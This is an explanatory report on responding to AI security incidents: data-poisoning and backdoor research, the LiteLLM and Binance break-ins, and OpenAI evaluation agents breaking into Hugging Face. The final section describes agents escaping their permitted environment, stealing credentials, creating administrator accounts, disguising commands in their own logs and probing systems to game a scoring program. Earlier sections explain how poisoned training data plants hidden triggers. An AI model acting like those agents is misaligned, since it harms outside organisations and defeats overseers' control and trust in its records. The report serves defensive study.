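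Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, which is true of the search for candidates more than of the final step. In that step they used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and neither would detect a model that recommends a bad investment. The adviser's provider would have to write a third score. Since it already knows the product, it could perhaps count how often the product's name appears.

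The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the triggers were fixed text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. A trigger that depends on meaning may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one had anything to do with it. This tested the memorisation step with a single setting and very short outputs, so the full scanner might do better. Still, a negative scan should not reassure the firm much if the adviser's trigger is something like "a client who mentions an inheritance".

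### How few documents it takes

Poisoned training data is harder to find because an attacker doesn't have to corrupt a large share of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) gives strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or double that amount.

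The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was supposed to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

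A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every size of model, with rises above 200. Seeing over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the share in Vassilev's slides.

The researchers found a similar result for fine-tuning, the stage at issue in the adviser scenario. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. How well the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

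The experiment does not show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial assistant. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not have to get past developers' filters. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. No model had more than 13 billion parameters.

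Later work has filled some of these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a poisoned comment on a web page is to reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. The overall chance was therefore about 0.13% per page, and an attacker who wanted 250 documents would need to try roughly 190,000 pages. That is a lot of work for a person but feasible for a program. (The researchers simulated the comments in stored copies of pages and did not post any.)

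They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, which is close to what happens to the financial adviser. The poison shifted the models' preferences, but clean fine-tuning removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. The smallest models kept about 40% of it, and those with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs the attacker's program. After three stages of clean training, the backdoor still worked on 92.7% of test prompts in the 4-billion-parameter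 model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so single attempts succeeded less often. The attack also used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as 250 of the documents in the 2025 experiment contained, though it sometimes worked with only 500,000. Hu and colleagues disagree with Graf and colleagues about whether larger models are safer, but the two groups planted different things. A vague preference may fade during clean training more easily than a specific rule that the training never contradicts.

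Ordinary tests would not have revealed the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and they almost never produced the command without the trigger.

### CoSAI's playbook for poisoned training data

The CoSAI framework's sample playbook for this kind of attack has only two steps. Software first scans the training data for label anomalies and shifts in its overall make-up. A person then reviews the scores, compares the suspicious items with known patterns of poisoning and confirms how likely poisoning is. The default settings refer to a single spreadsheet-style file and treat scores above 0.85 as anomalous.

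The playbook ends there, whatever the reviewer has concluded. CoSAI labels it a detection playbook, so stopping there is not exactly a mistake, but the framework's prompt injection playbook at least includes a step to alert the security team. A team that confirmed poisoning would have to find its next step in the framework's general advice on eradication and recovery, which mentions retraining from a trusted baseline.

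The scan suits a spam filter, whose examples have labels that can be wrong, much better than it suits a language model. In the 2025 experiment, the 250 documents were too small a part of the data to cause a visible overall shift. A scan might have detected their strings of random tokens, but the technical notes that Hu and colleagues used would each have looked unremarkable. The financial firm could not run the playbook because it does not have the data.

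Starting from the harmful answer would be more useful. The firm would send the provider the recorded conversations. The provider would save the weights and data, trace the answer to training examples that may have caused it, and check who supplied them and when. If one contractor had supplied them all, the provider could quarantine everything else from that contractor before proving that any individual example was poisoned. Meanwhile, the firm would switch off the transaction tool.

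### Removing the poison

| Remedy | Cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Low, if the provider kept it | High only if that version predates the poison |
| Retraining on cleaned data | Moderate for fine-tuning, very high for pretraining | Highest, if the starting model is clean and engineers found all the poison |
| Further training on clean data | Moderate | Unpredictable |
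| Unlearning | Moderate, with specialist work | Uncertain, especially if the trigger is unknown |

Rollback takes minutes and needs no new training, but the provider has to know which version was the last good one. It can't infer that from the date of the first complaint. The adviser steered clients for several weeks before anyone investigated, and the poison may have been in the model long before a client happened to trigger it.

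The provider could replay the bad conversations on each stored version. Since models choose words partly by chance, it would need many attempts. If a version steers one conversation in 50, 60 attempts would have about a 30% chance of showing nothing wrong, and it would take about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%. Even a version that never misbehaves may be poisoned. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor rarely appeared after pretraining and emerged only when clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites other research in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger. If the provider returned to such a base model and fine-tuned it again, the problem would come back.

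The data's history is therefore a better guide than the model's behaviour for choosing which version to restore. If the provider has traced the steering to certain examples and knows when they entered the data, it can choose a version trained before that date. Without such records, rollback is a reasonable way to contain the incident, but it is not evidence of recovery.

Retraining gives the best assurance, but the work involved depends on where the poison is. In the adviser scenario, the provider would only have to repeat the fine-tuning without the bad examples. If the poison were in the pretraining data, the provider might have to retrain the model from scratch, which few companies would do on suspicion alone. Retraining can also fail if the provider misses some of the bad examples. If an attacker planted 400 and the provider found 150, the remaining 250 could still be enough for a working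 backdoor.

Responders can keep the poisoned model and train it further on clean examples, hoping to displace the bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Its trigger had no visible effect after further training on clean pairs of better and worse answers from Anthropic's collection of human preferences. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training and data from the same collection, but their backdoor fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

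Subject matter may explain the difference. The backdoor that disappeared made a model comply with harmful requests, which the preference data directly discourages. The one that persisted concerned commands on a computer, and the model probably learned very little about those from that data. If so, the adviser's provider should include many examples of sound advice about similar products. Even then, a backdoor can stop working in tests without having disappeared. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a model against its own bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect.

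Unlearning aims to remove one thing a model has learned while leaving the rest intact. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes one approach, in which engineers build a smaller clean model and then train the poisoned one to imitate its internal representations. They can also prune suspicious-looking attention heads (parts of the network that relate words to one another). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that disturbing a model's internal states during training improved removal even when the engineers did not know the trigger, but that this offers no general guarantee. Engineers who don't know the trigger can't easily check whether the model has forgotten it, and they may damage useful abilities while trying to remove it.

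In the adviser case, the best course seems to be to keep the transaction tool off, use an older version for simple questions if its data history is clean, and repeat the fine-tuning without anything from the suspect source. Further training and unlearning make more sense when the poison is in the pretraining data and the provider cannot afford to repeat pretraining. The provider would then need to keep monitoring the assistant and tightly limit what it can do.

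### The record of real cases

None of these methods has published results against an attacker who secretly poisoned a company's model. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 of their 47 test models themselves. They downloaded the other two, which both had "backdoor" in their names, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Graf and colleagues simulated their comments, and Hu and colleagues built their agents for the experiment. None of the case studies in CoSAI's framework describes a poisoned model in commercial use, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a set of real investigations.

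The fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo comes closest to a real deployment because it used a commercial model through a public service. But the researchers poisoned their own copy, so while the experiment shows that a customer's data can corrupt that customer's version of a model, it isn't evidence that anyone has done this to somebody else.

A report of a "malicious model" can also be misleading. Microsoft distinguishes poisoned weights from ordinary malware hidden in a model file, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. Security teams can look for the malware with familiar scanners, but finding it does not show what the model has learned.

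Poisoning may be missing from the record because it is rare. Attackers have easier options that work immediately, such as a stolen password or a false page in a retrieval store. Poisoning may also be fairly common but unnoticed, since a backdoored model passes normal tests and few outsiders can inspect the weights. A provider that did find poison would have commercial reasons to say little about it. The financial firm therefore has reason to check the retrieval store, prompts and recent updates before it accuses the provider of having a poisoned model, and to save the evidence it would need if those checks found nothing.

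## Ordinary break-ins that reached AI tools at LiteLLM and Binance, 2026

Attackers can harm a company that uses AI by stealing a password, without poisoning a model. In March 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software package that connects applications to many companies' models. In October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of its AI tools during the theft. Both cases are a good test of the view that most AI incidents are conventional break-ins and need no special response plan.

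### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM lets a programmer call models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and AWS Bedrock in the same way, so a firm can change models without rewriting its product, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). A machine that runs LiteLLM may therefore hold API keys (the secret codes that identify a customer to a provider) for several providers. People and automated systems install the package 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public site for Python software.

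The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. A group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy on 19 March, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy to check the software, and the developers had not specified which version to fetch. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, believe that the tampered scanner read the passwords for publishing the package, which were available to every step of the build (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026).

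The timeline below draws on Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026), on Dholakia and Jaff, and on PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI gives intervals instead of clock times, so the two approximate times assume that the intervals start at the first upload.

| 24 March, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They publish version 1.82.8, whose malware runs whenever any Python program starts |
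| 11:48 | The research company FutureSearch discovers the malware |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first of 13 reports from users |
| 12:44 | The attackers flood the public discussion of the malware with automated messages and use a hijacked maintainer's account to close it |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM's team and PyPI have deleted both versions |

The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, API keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. On clusters managed with Kubernetes, a common system for running software, it also tried to install a lasting backdoor on every machine.

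FutureSearch noticed the malware in LiteLLM because of a bug. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes how a plugin in the AI coding tool Cursor fetched LiteLLM without anyone asking for it. The malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, and this repeated until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that the thieves would still be at work undetected if their code had been better. That is probably too pessimistic. Three days later, the same campaign put malware in telnyx, a package for telephone services, and PyPI received its first report within 1 hour and 45 minutes, although security researchers were by then looking for it.

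LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At the usual rate for all versions together, about 1,700 a minute, there would have been only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

LiteLLM published two user-written scripts that search for the malicious versions in automated builds that started between 08:00 and 12:44. According to PyPI, the package was still available for almost half an hour after 12:44, so a company that changed only the date in the script could miss an infected build. LiteLLM's written advice uses a safer window, which runs until 16:00.

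One company's build system may download a package dozens of times a day, so the number of downloads doesn't show how many victims there were. LiteLLM's hosted service and its official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the software and everything it needs) were safe, as were users who had specified an older version. The users at greatest risk had let their systems fetch the latest version, which PyPI estimates was the case for 40 to 50% of installations. Some of these users had never chosen LiteLLM, because it came with an agent framework or a plugin.

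### Replacing keys at several providers

LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen, replace them all, and then look for the malicious file. FutureSearch advised removing the package, clearing stored copies of it, looking for the backdoor, and replacing the credentials last. FutureSearch's order is safer if the user works on the infected machine, since the malware in version 1.82.8 could steal the new keys as soon as a Python program started, but it leaves the old keys working in the meantime. It would be better to disconnect the machine, copy the evidence and cancel the old keys from a clean computer straight away. The team can then rebuild the machine from scratch, which is more reliable than searching for everything the malware may have left behind.

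Neither set of instructions includes asking model providers whether anyone has used the stolen keys. Replacing a key stops further misuse but does not reveal or undo what a thief did with it. The work also differs between accounts.

| Account | What to replace | What to check from 24 March until the old key stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider used directly, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Every API key on the machine | Requests, models and spending, and any changes to uploaded files or fine-tuned models |
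| Cloud service that offers models, such as Azure or Bedrock | Cloud access keys, and any temporary logins created with them | The same, plus new user accounts, new machines and changes to stored model files or training data |
| The company's own LiteLLM gateway | The administrator's key, keys issued to staff and the database password | Changes to the list of models and to the rules for which requests go where |
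| Code and deployment systems | Publishing tokens and login keys | New releases, and edits to system prompts or tool settings |

The cloud row is the most urgent for many companies, because a key for one model service may also give access to file storage and databases. If a key can only send prompts to a model, the risk to its owner is mostly a large bill.

Suppose the software firm in the boiler case had installed version 1.82.8. A thief's requests would reach the model provider with a valid key, so the provider could not easily tell them from the firm's own. The firm couldn't see them because they would not pass through its systems. But if the firm normally sends all its requests through a gateway that logs them, the two companies can compare records. Any request in the provider's records but not in the gateway's log probably came from someone else. If the provider supplies only daily totals,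 a few hundred extra requests could easily go unnoticed.

The firm would also have to know which of its products used which key, because cancelling a key without knowing this might take the boiler assistant offline. This is a good reason to give each product its own key with a spending limit, even if nobody ever attacks the firm.

### The theft from Binance

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report Binance published on 3 November. In June an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool he found through a search engine. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* adds that he was looking for an AI coding tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. Most ordinary incident response plans would include these steps, but the attackers had already learned what he worked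 on and with whom.

In September they approached another engineer, who wanted a new job, posing as a fictitious employer. They interviewed him several times, once in a video call with the supposed chief executive, then gave him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. They also found a token for deploying software, Onchain Diary reports. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million XRP, and they then took bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

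Binance's first public account, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, described an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention AI. In it, Binance announced that it had suspended deposits and withdrawals, cancelled the authorisation of the affected addresses and asked partners to freeze stolen funds. Binance also rebuilt systems and withdrew the credentials of the engineers concerned, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). By 3 November partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and on 26 November Binance said it had restored withdrawals.

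The FBI blamed North Korea two days after the theft. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the bureau identified the hackers as a group called TraderTraitor, published a list of the addresses holding the stolen money and asked the industry to block transactions from them. North Korea denies involvement. The list was useful because any exchange can check a payment against it without knowing how the thieves got in. If attackers had instead changed an AI tool's instructions, investigators would have had no comparable list to circulate.

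### The hijacked tool

Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps: a tampered package manager, a false recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he says. In his view, this is the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with their victim's AI. Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews because his firm sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, but his list matches what Binance has reported.

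The tool's importance is harder to judge. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's account is preliminary and does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft. Neither Constantin nor Segal explains what kind of tool it was, what it was allowed to do, or whether the attackers could have reached the two developers without it.

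If the tool searched code and documents with the second engineer's own permissions, it probably just saved the attackers time, and responders could treat it like any other program on his laptop. If it had its own credentials with wider access than his, someone would have had to find and cancel those too. In the worst of these cases, the attackers changed the tool's standing instructions or stored memory. It might then have kept acting on those changes after Binance had replaced every credential, much as instructions planted in Copilot's memory survived a password change.

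Investigators could use the tool's logs to distinguish these possibilities, if Binance kept them. They would need the requests made from the engineer's account, the documents the tool read, the commands it ran and the credentials it used. They would also want a record of every change to its instructions and memory since September, when the approaches to the second engineer began. The attackers waited nine days between using the tool and stealing the money, so an alert about unusual requests might have arrived in time, although their requests may have looked like an engineer's normal work.

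Segal also points out that an employee who reports a suspicious coding test has to admit to having looked for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report. This is easy to do, and an early report would give responders more time, whatever tools the attackers planned to use next.

### The argument for an ordinary plan

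People who think conventional incident response is enough can accept that AI systems have weaknesses of their own. They can argue that a company has limited time and money and that attackers usually choose the easiest way in, so the company should first learn to do conventional response well.

Both cases strongly support this argument, since several measures that require no knowledge of language models could have helped. LiteLLM's developers could have specified a trusted version of Trivy and used short-lived publishing credentials, and they have since moved toward both. LiteLLM's users could have used lock files, which list the exact package versions to install along with a hash of each. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes installers ignore releases less than, say, three days old. It would have kept out both malicious versions. At Binance, the second engineer could have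 run the coding test on a disposable virtual machine, as Segal advises. A narrower deployment permission might also have stopped the final step.

The people who contained the LiteLLM attack evidently did not need to know what the package was for, since PyPI's staff responded in much the same way to the attack on telnyx, which is not an AI package. They asked the maintainers of both packages to replace their publishing tokens, removed the malicious releases and recommended the same safeguards. Trusted users reported telnyx, and an automated system then quarantined it 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, somewhat slower than for LiteLLM.

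Recovery was also easier than it would be with a poisoned model. LiteLLM's team compared the 20 most recent clean releases with the public source code, checked them for signs of the malware and published a hash for each, so users could go back to version 1.82.6 with some confidence. Developers can't do the same with a model trained on poisoned data, because there is no source code to compare its weights against.

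An AI tool has an account and permissions, like other software. Under a good ordinary plan, responders already find out what a hijacked account could reach, read its logs and cancel its access. On this view, a company only has to extend the plan to cover its AI tools.

### Where the ordinary plan runs out

The argument is strongest for prevention and the first hours of a response, and weaker for the later work of finding out what the attackers reached and making sure they left nothing behind.

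| Task | What an ordinary plan covers | What takes knowledge of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM: contain | Disconnect infected machines, cancel stolen keys | Which products depend on each key, and how to run them without it |
| LiteLLM: find the extent | Search build records and network logs for the malware | Which models, uploaded files and stored conversations each key could reach |
| LiteLLM: recover | Rebuild machines, install a clean version | Whether prompts, retrieval stores, training data and model files match saved copies |
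| Binance: contain | Stop withdrawals, cancel tokens | How to suspend the AI tool and cancel credentials of its own |
| Binance: find the extent | Trace logins, deployments and payments | What the attackers asked the tool to do, and what it did in response |
| Binance: recover | Rebuild systems, replace credentials | Whether anyone changed the tool's instructions, memory or connected documents |

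An experienced security team could do some of the work in the last column without much help. Anyone who can read a list of permissions can find out which files a key opened. The recovery rows are harder, because an AI tool's behaviour depends on text as well as permissions. For example, an attacker could add a sentence to the internal guide that an engineering assistant consults, telling it to include a certain outside account whenever it sets up access to a server. Even if the security team then replaced every laptop and password, the assistant would give the attacker access again the next time an engineer asked it to set up a server. The guide would contain no malware, and the engineer's request would be legitimate.

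No public account of either case describes tampering with prompts, data or models. But the LiteLLM malware took cloud credentials, and at some companies a thief could have used these to edit a retrieval store, add examples to a fine-tuning set or replace a model file. A team that looked only for unfamiliar logins and new machines might not notice such changes. If the company had saved hashes of its prompts, documents and models before 24 March, checking for changes might take an afternoon. Without hashes, the team would have to read through the edit history, if there was one.

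HackerNoon's responder wrote that the steps for LiteLLM "are not obvious" and that the attack reached people who had never meant to install LiteLLM. This supports keeping a better software inventory as much as having an AI plan. A company needs to know that its coding assistant's plugin can fetch packages by itself, but an ordinary inventory could easily list the assistant and miss the plugin.

Binance is spending more on detection that uses AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. This may help, but the software will need access to sensitive logs and systems, so it will be one more tool for an attacker to hijack. Tighter limits on what internal AI tools may do would address the 20 October step more directly.

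Nelson asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance. The LiteLLM and Binance break-ins seem to justify adding a few pages to an ordinary incident response plan, covering model providers' keys, AI tools' permissions and the text those tools rely on. They don't justify a separate plan, and a company that has neither pinned its package versions nor limited its deployment tokens should do that first.

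However, two cases cannot show that most AI incidents are conventional. Someone discovered the LiteLLM malware because a machine crashed, and the $6.3 billion loss was too large for Binance to overlook. An attacker who quietly changed what an assistant tells customers would cause no crash or missing funds, so such attacks are less likely to become public. Conventional break-ins may well be the majority, but the known cases probably exaggerate their share.

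## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left the environment they were permitted to work in and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No person had instructed them to do so, whereas the attacks on LiteLLM and Binance were carried out by people. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test.

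Hugging Face's staff knew none of this when they found intruders on their machines, and they spent about a week responding before they learned that the agents were OpenAI's. As in the boiler case, different companies held different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face had records of what the intruders did to its systems, while OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning and could switch the agents off.

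### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to language models that sort through the company's security records. The models flagged several signals that together pointed to an intrusion. The agents got in on Saturday 11 July, and staff locked them out on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that an alert may have waited over the weekend.

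The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, one team saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the same kind of message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

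On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the internal service. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were online again and had set up a new message board.

The responders had plenty of evidence on 5 July but misjudged what kind of incident it was. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had seen it. The responders repaired a compromised service and then let the same kind of agent back in. A team that treats a hijacked assistant as a software fault could easily make the same mistake.

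### How the companies connected their cases

The times in this table are in UTC.

| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Locks out the agents and asks Modal, a cloud company, to shut them out of a customer's program there |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Publishes its notice, having reported the break-in to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
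| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by internal accounts |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company, and contacts Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | Confirms that it has already replaced two of those credentials, and that the name of an OpenAI server appears in its own investigation |
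| 21 July | OpenAI | Announces that its models were responsible |

Stolen credentials, a common indicator of compromise, connected the two investigations. The companies might have made the connection sooner, because on 10 July Hugging Face's systems had blocked some agents as bots when their requests came from an OpenAI server. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server name, or whether the two companies discussed technical evidence on 17 July. If they had exchanged lists of suspicious addresses and accounts that day, OpenAI might have stopped the agents two days earlier.

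The delay also affected OpenAI. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the evaluation, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of a research cluster.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." That is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own machines, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had also discovered the break-in at Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Counting from the sightings in late May, the delay was nearly eight weeks.

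### What the companies shut off and kept

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

OpenAI's shutdown took longer because it involved models as well as machines. On 20 July the company blocked the evaluation completely, cut off outbound network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reportedly stopped all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, and two days later it ended training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family still running with little traffic. A provider withdrawing a poisoned model could also miss a running copy, so it needs a list of every copy before an incident.

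Both companies kept useful evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. OpenAI saved the files that the agents had stored elsewhere, then removed them from public view. It also restricted access to the model's weights. It wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines, but does not say whether it copied their disks first.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse its log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days they would have expected. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident. That seems sound for any company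 that expects to use AI in an investigation, although a small firm may find it simpler to arrange access through a security contractor.

OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users. That will help in a future incident, but a victim needs such access on the first day of an attack, when the provider may not know that its own model is involved.

### What users were told and what is still unknown

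In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its published software was clean. It did not know which model the intruders were using, and was still assessing whether they had reached customers' or partners' data.

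OpenAI told its customers that the incident had not affected their data. On 28 July it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. It did not say whether anyone would notify the account owners.

Hugging Face worded its reassurances carefully, but readers could still infer too much from them. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left. Similarly, although the software that users downloaded was clean, the agents had been able to write to the company's code. OpenAI later reported that the agents had altered a private code repository at Hugging Face and started an automated build, though nothing from it reached a release.

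OpenAI's report does not establish whether strangers downloaded the private data that the agents copied into public datasets. Sources also disagree on how long the attack lasted. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place over four and a half days, while The Decoder gives two and a half. The longer figure may include preparations from 9 July onward. OpenAI is still reviewing why the warnings of May and June did not reach the right people.

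On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to its report, agents in an unrelated test had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials on 26 May. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time, and an attack on another company is not an obvious result of a compromised internal service.

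### What the agents' transcripts added

Infrastructure logs can show that an intruder read a file, but seldom why. A company that runs AI agents may also have transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine these transcripts. Two were from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board.

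The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A few agents assigned work to the others. Hugging Face had correctly concluded from its logs that the intruders were a swarm of automated agents, but it could not have seen how they divided the work, because most of the planning took place on OpenAI's machines.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. On 21 July OpenAI believed that the models had been looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. But the agents thought that the scoring program would check how they had obtained an answer and disqualify them for cheating, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no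 such check.

An intruder's goal affects containment, because responders who think the intruder wants a particular dataset will guard that dataset first. But these agents had reason to look at almost anything that might reveal how the test worked, including servers that held no answers.

Transcripts can also help responders judge whether containment succeeded. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The researchers suspect an outside process ended them but could not identify it. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. Some of the remaining agents noticed their credentials no longer worked. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, which a responder would want to know before restoring access.

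An agent can falsify parts of its own record. The agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another, and the researchers detected this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded what the agents sent, even where a different command ran. Investigators should compare a transcript with logs from a machine that the agent could not alter.

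The researchers say that OpenAI chose the dates and questions and could remove confidential information from the report. Their work did not cover OpenAI's response or the attack on its systems after 13 July. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they call the agents often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also say they considered the risk that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

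The researchers' findings on the agents' motive are still convincing, because hundreds of agents discussed the scoring program in messages they had no obvious reason to fake. The report is weaker evidence of how well OpenAI responded, because the researchers did not investigate the response. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help with the response and check key findings, but because CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, its work does not replace an independent review.

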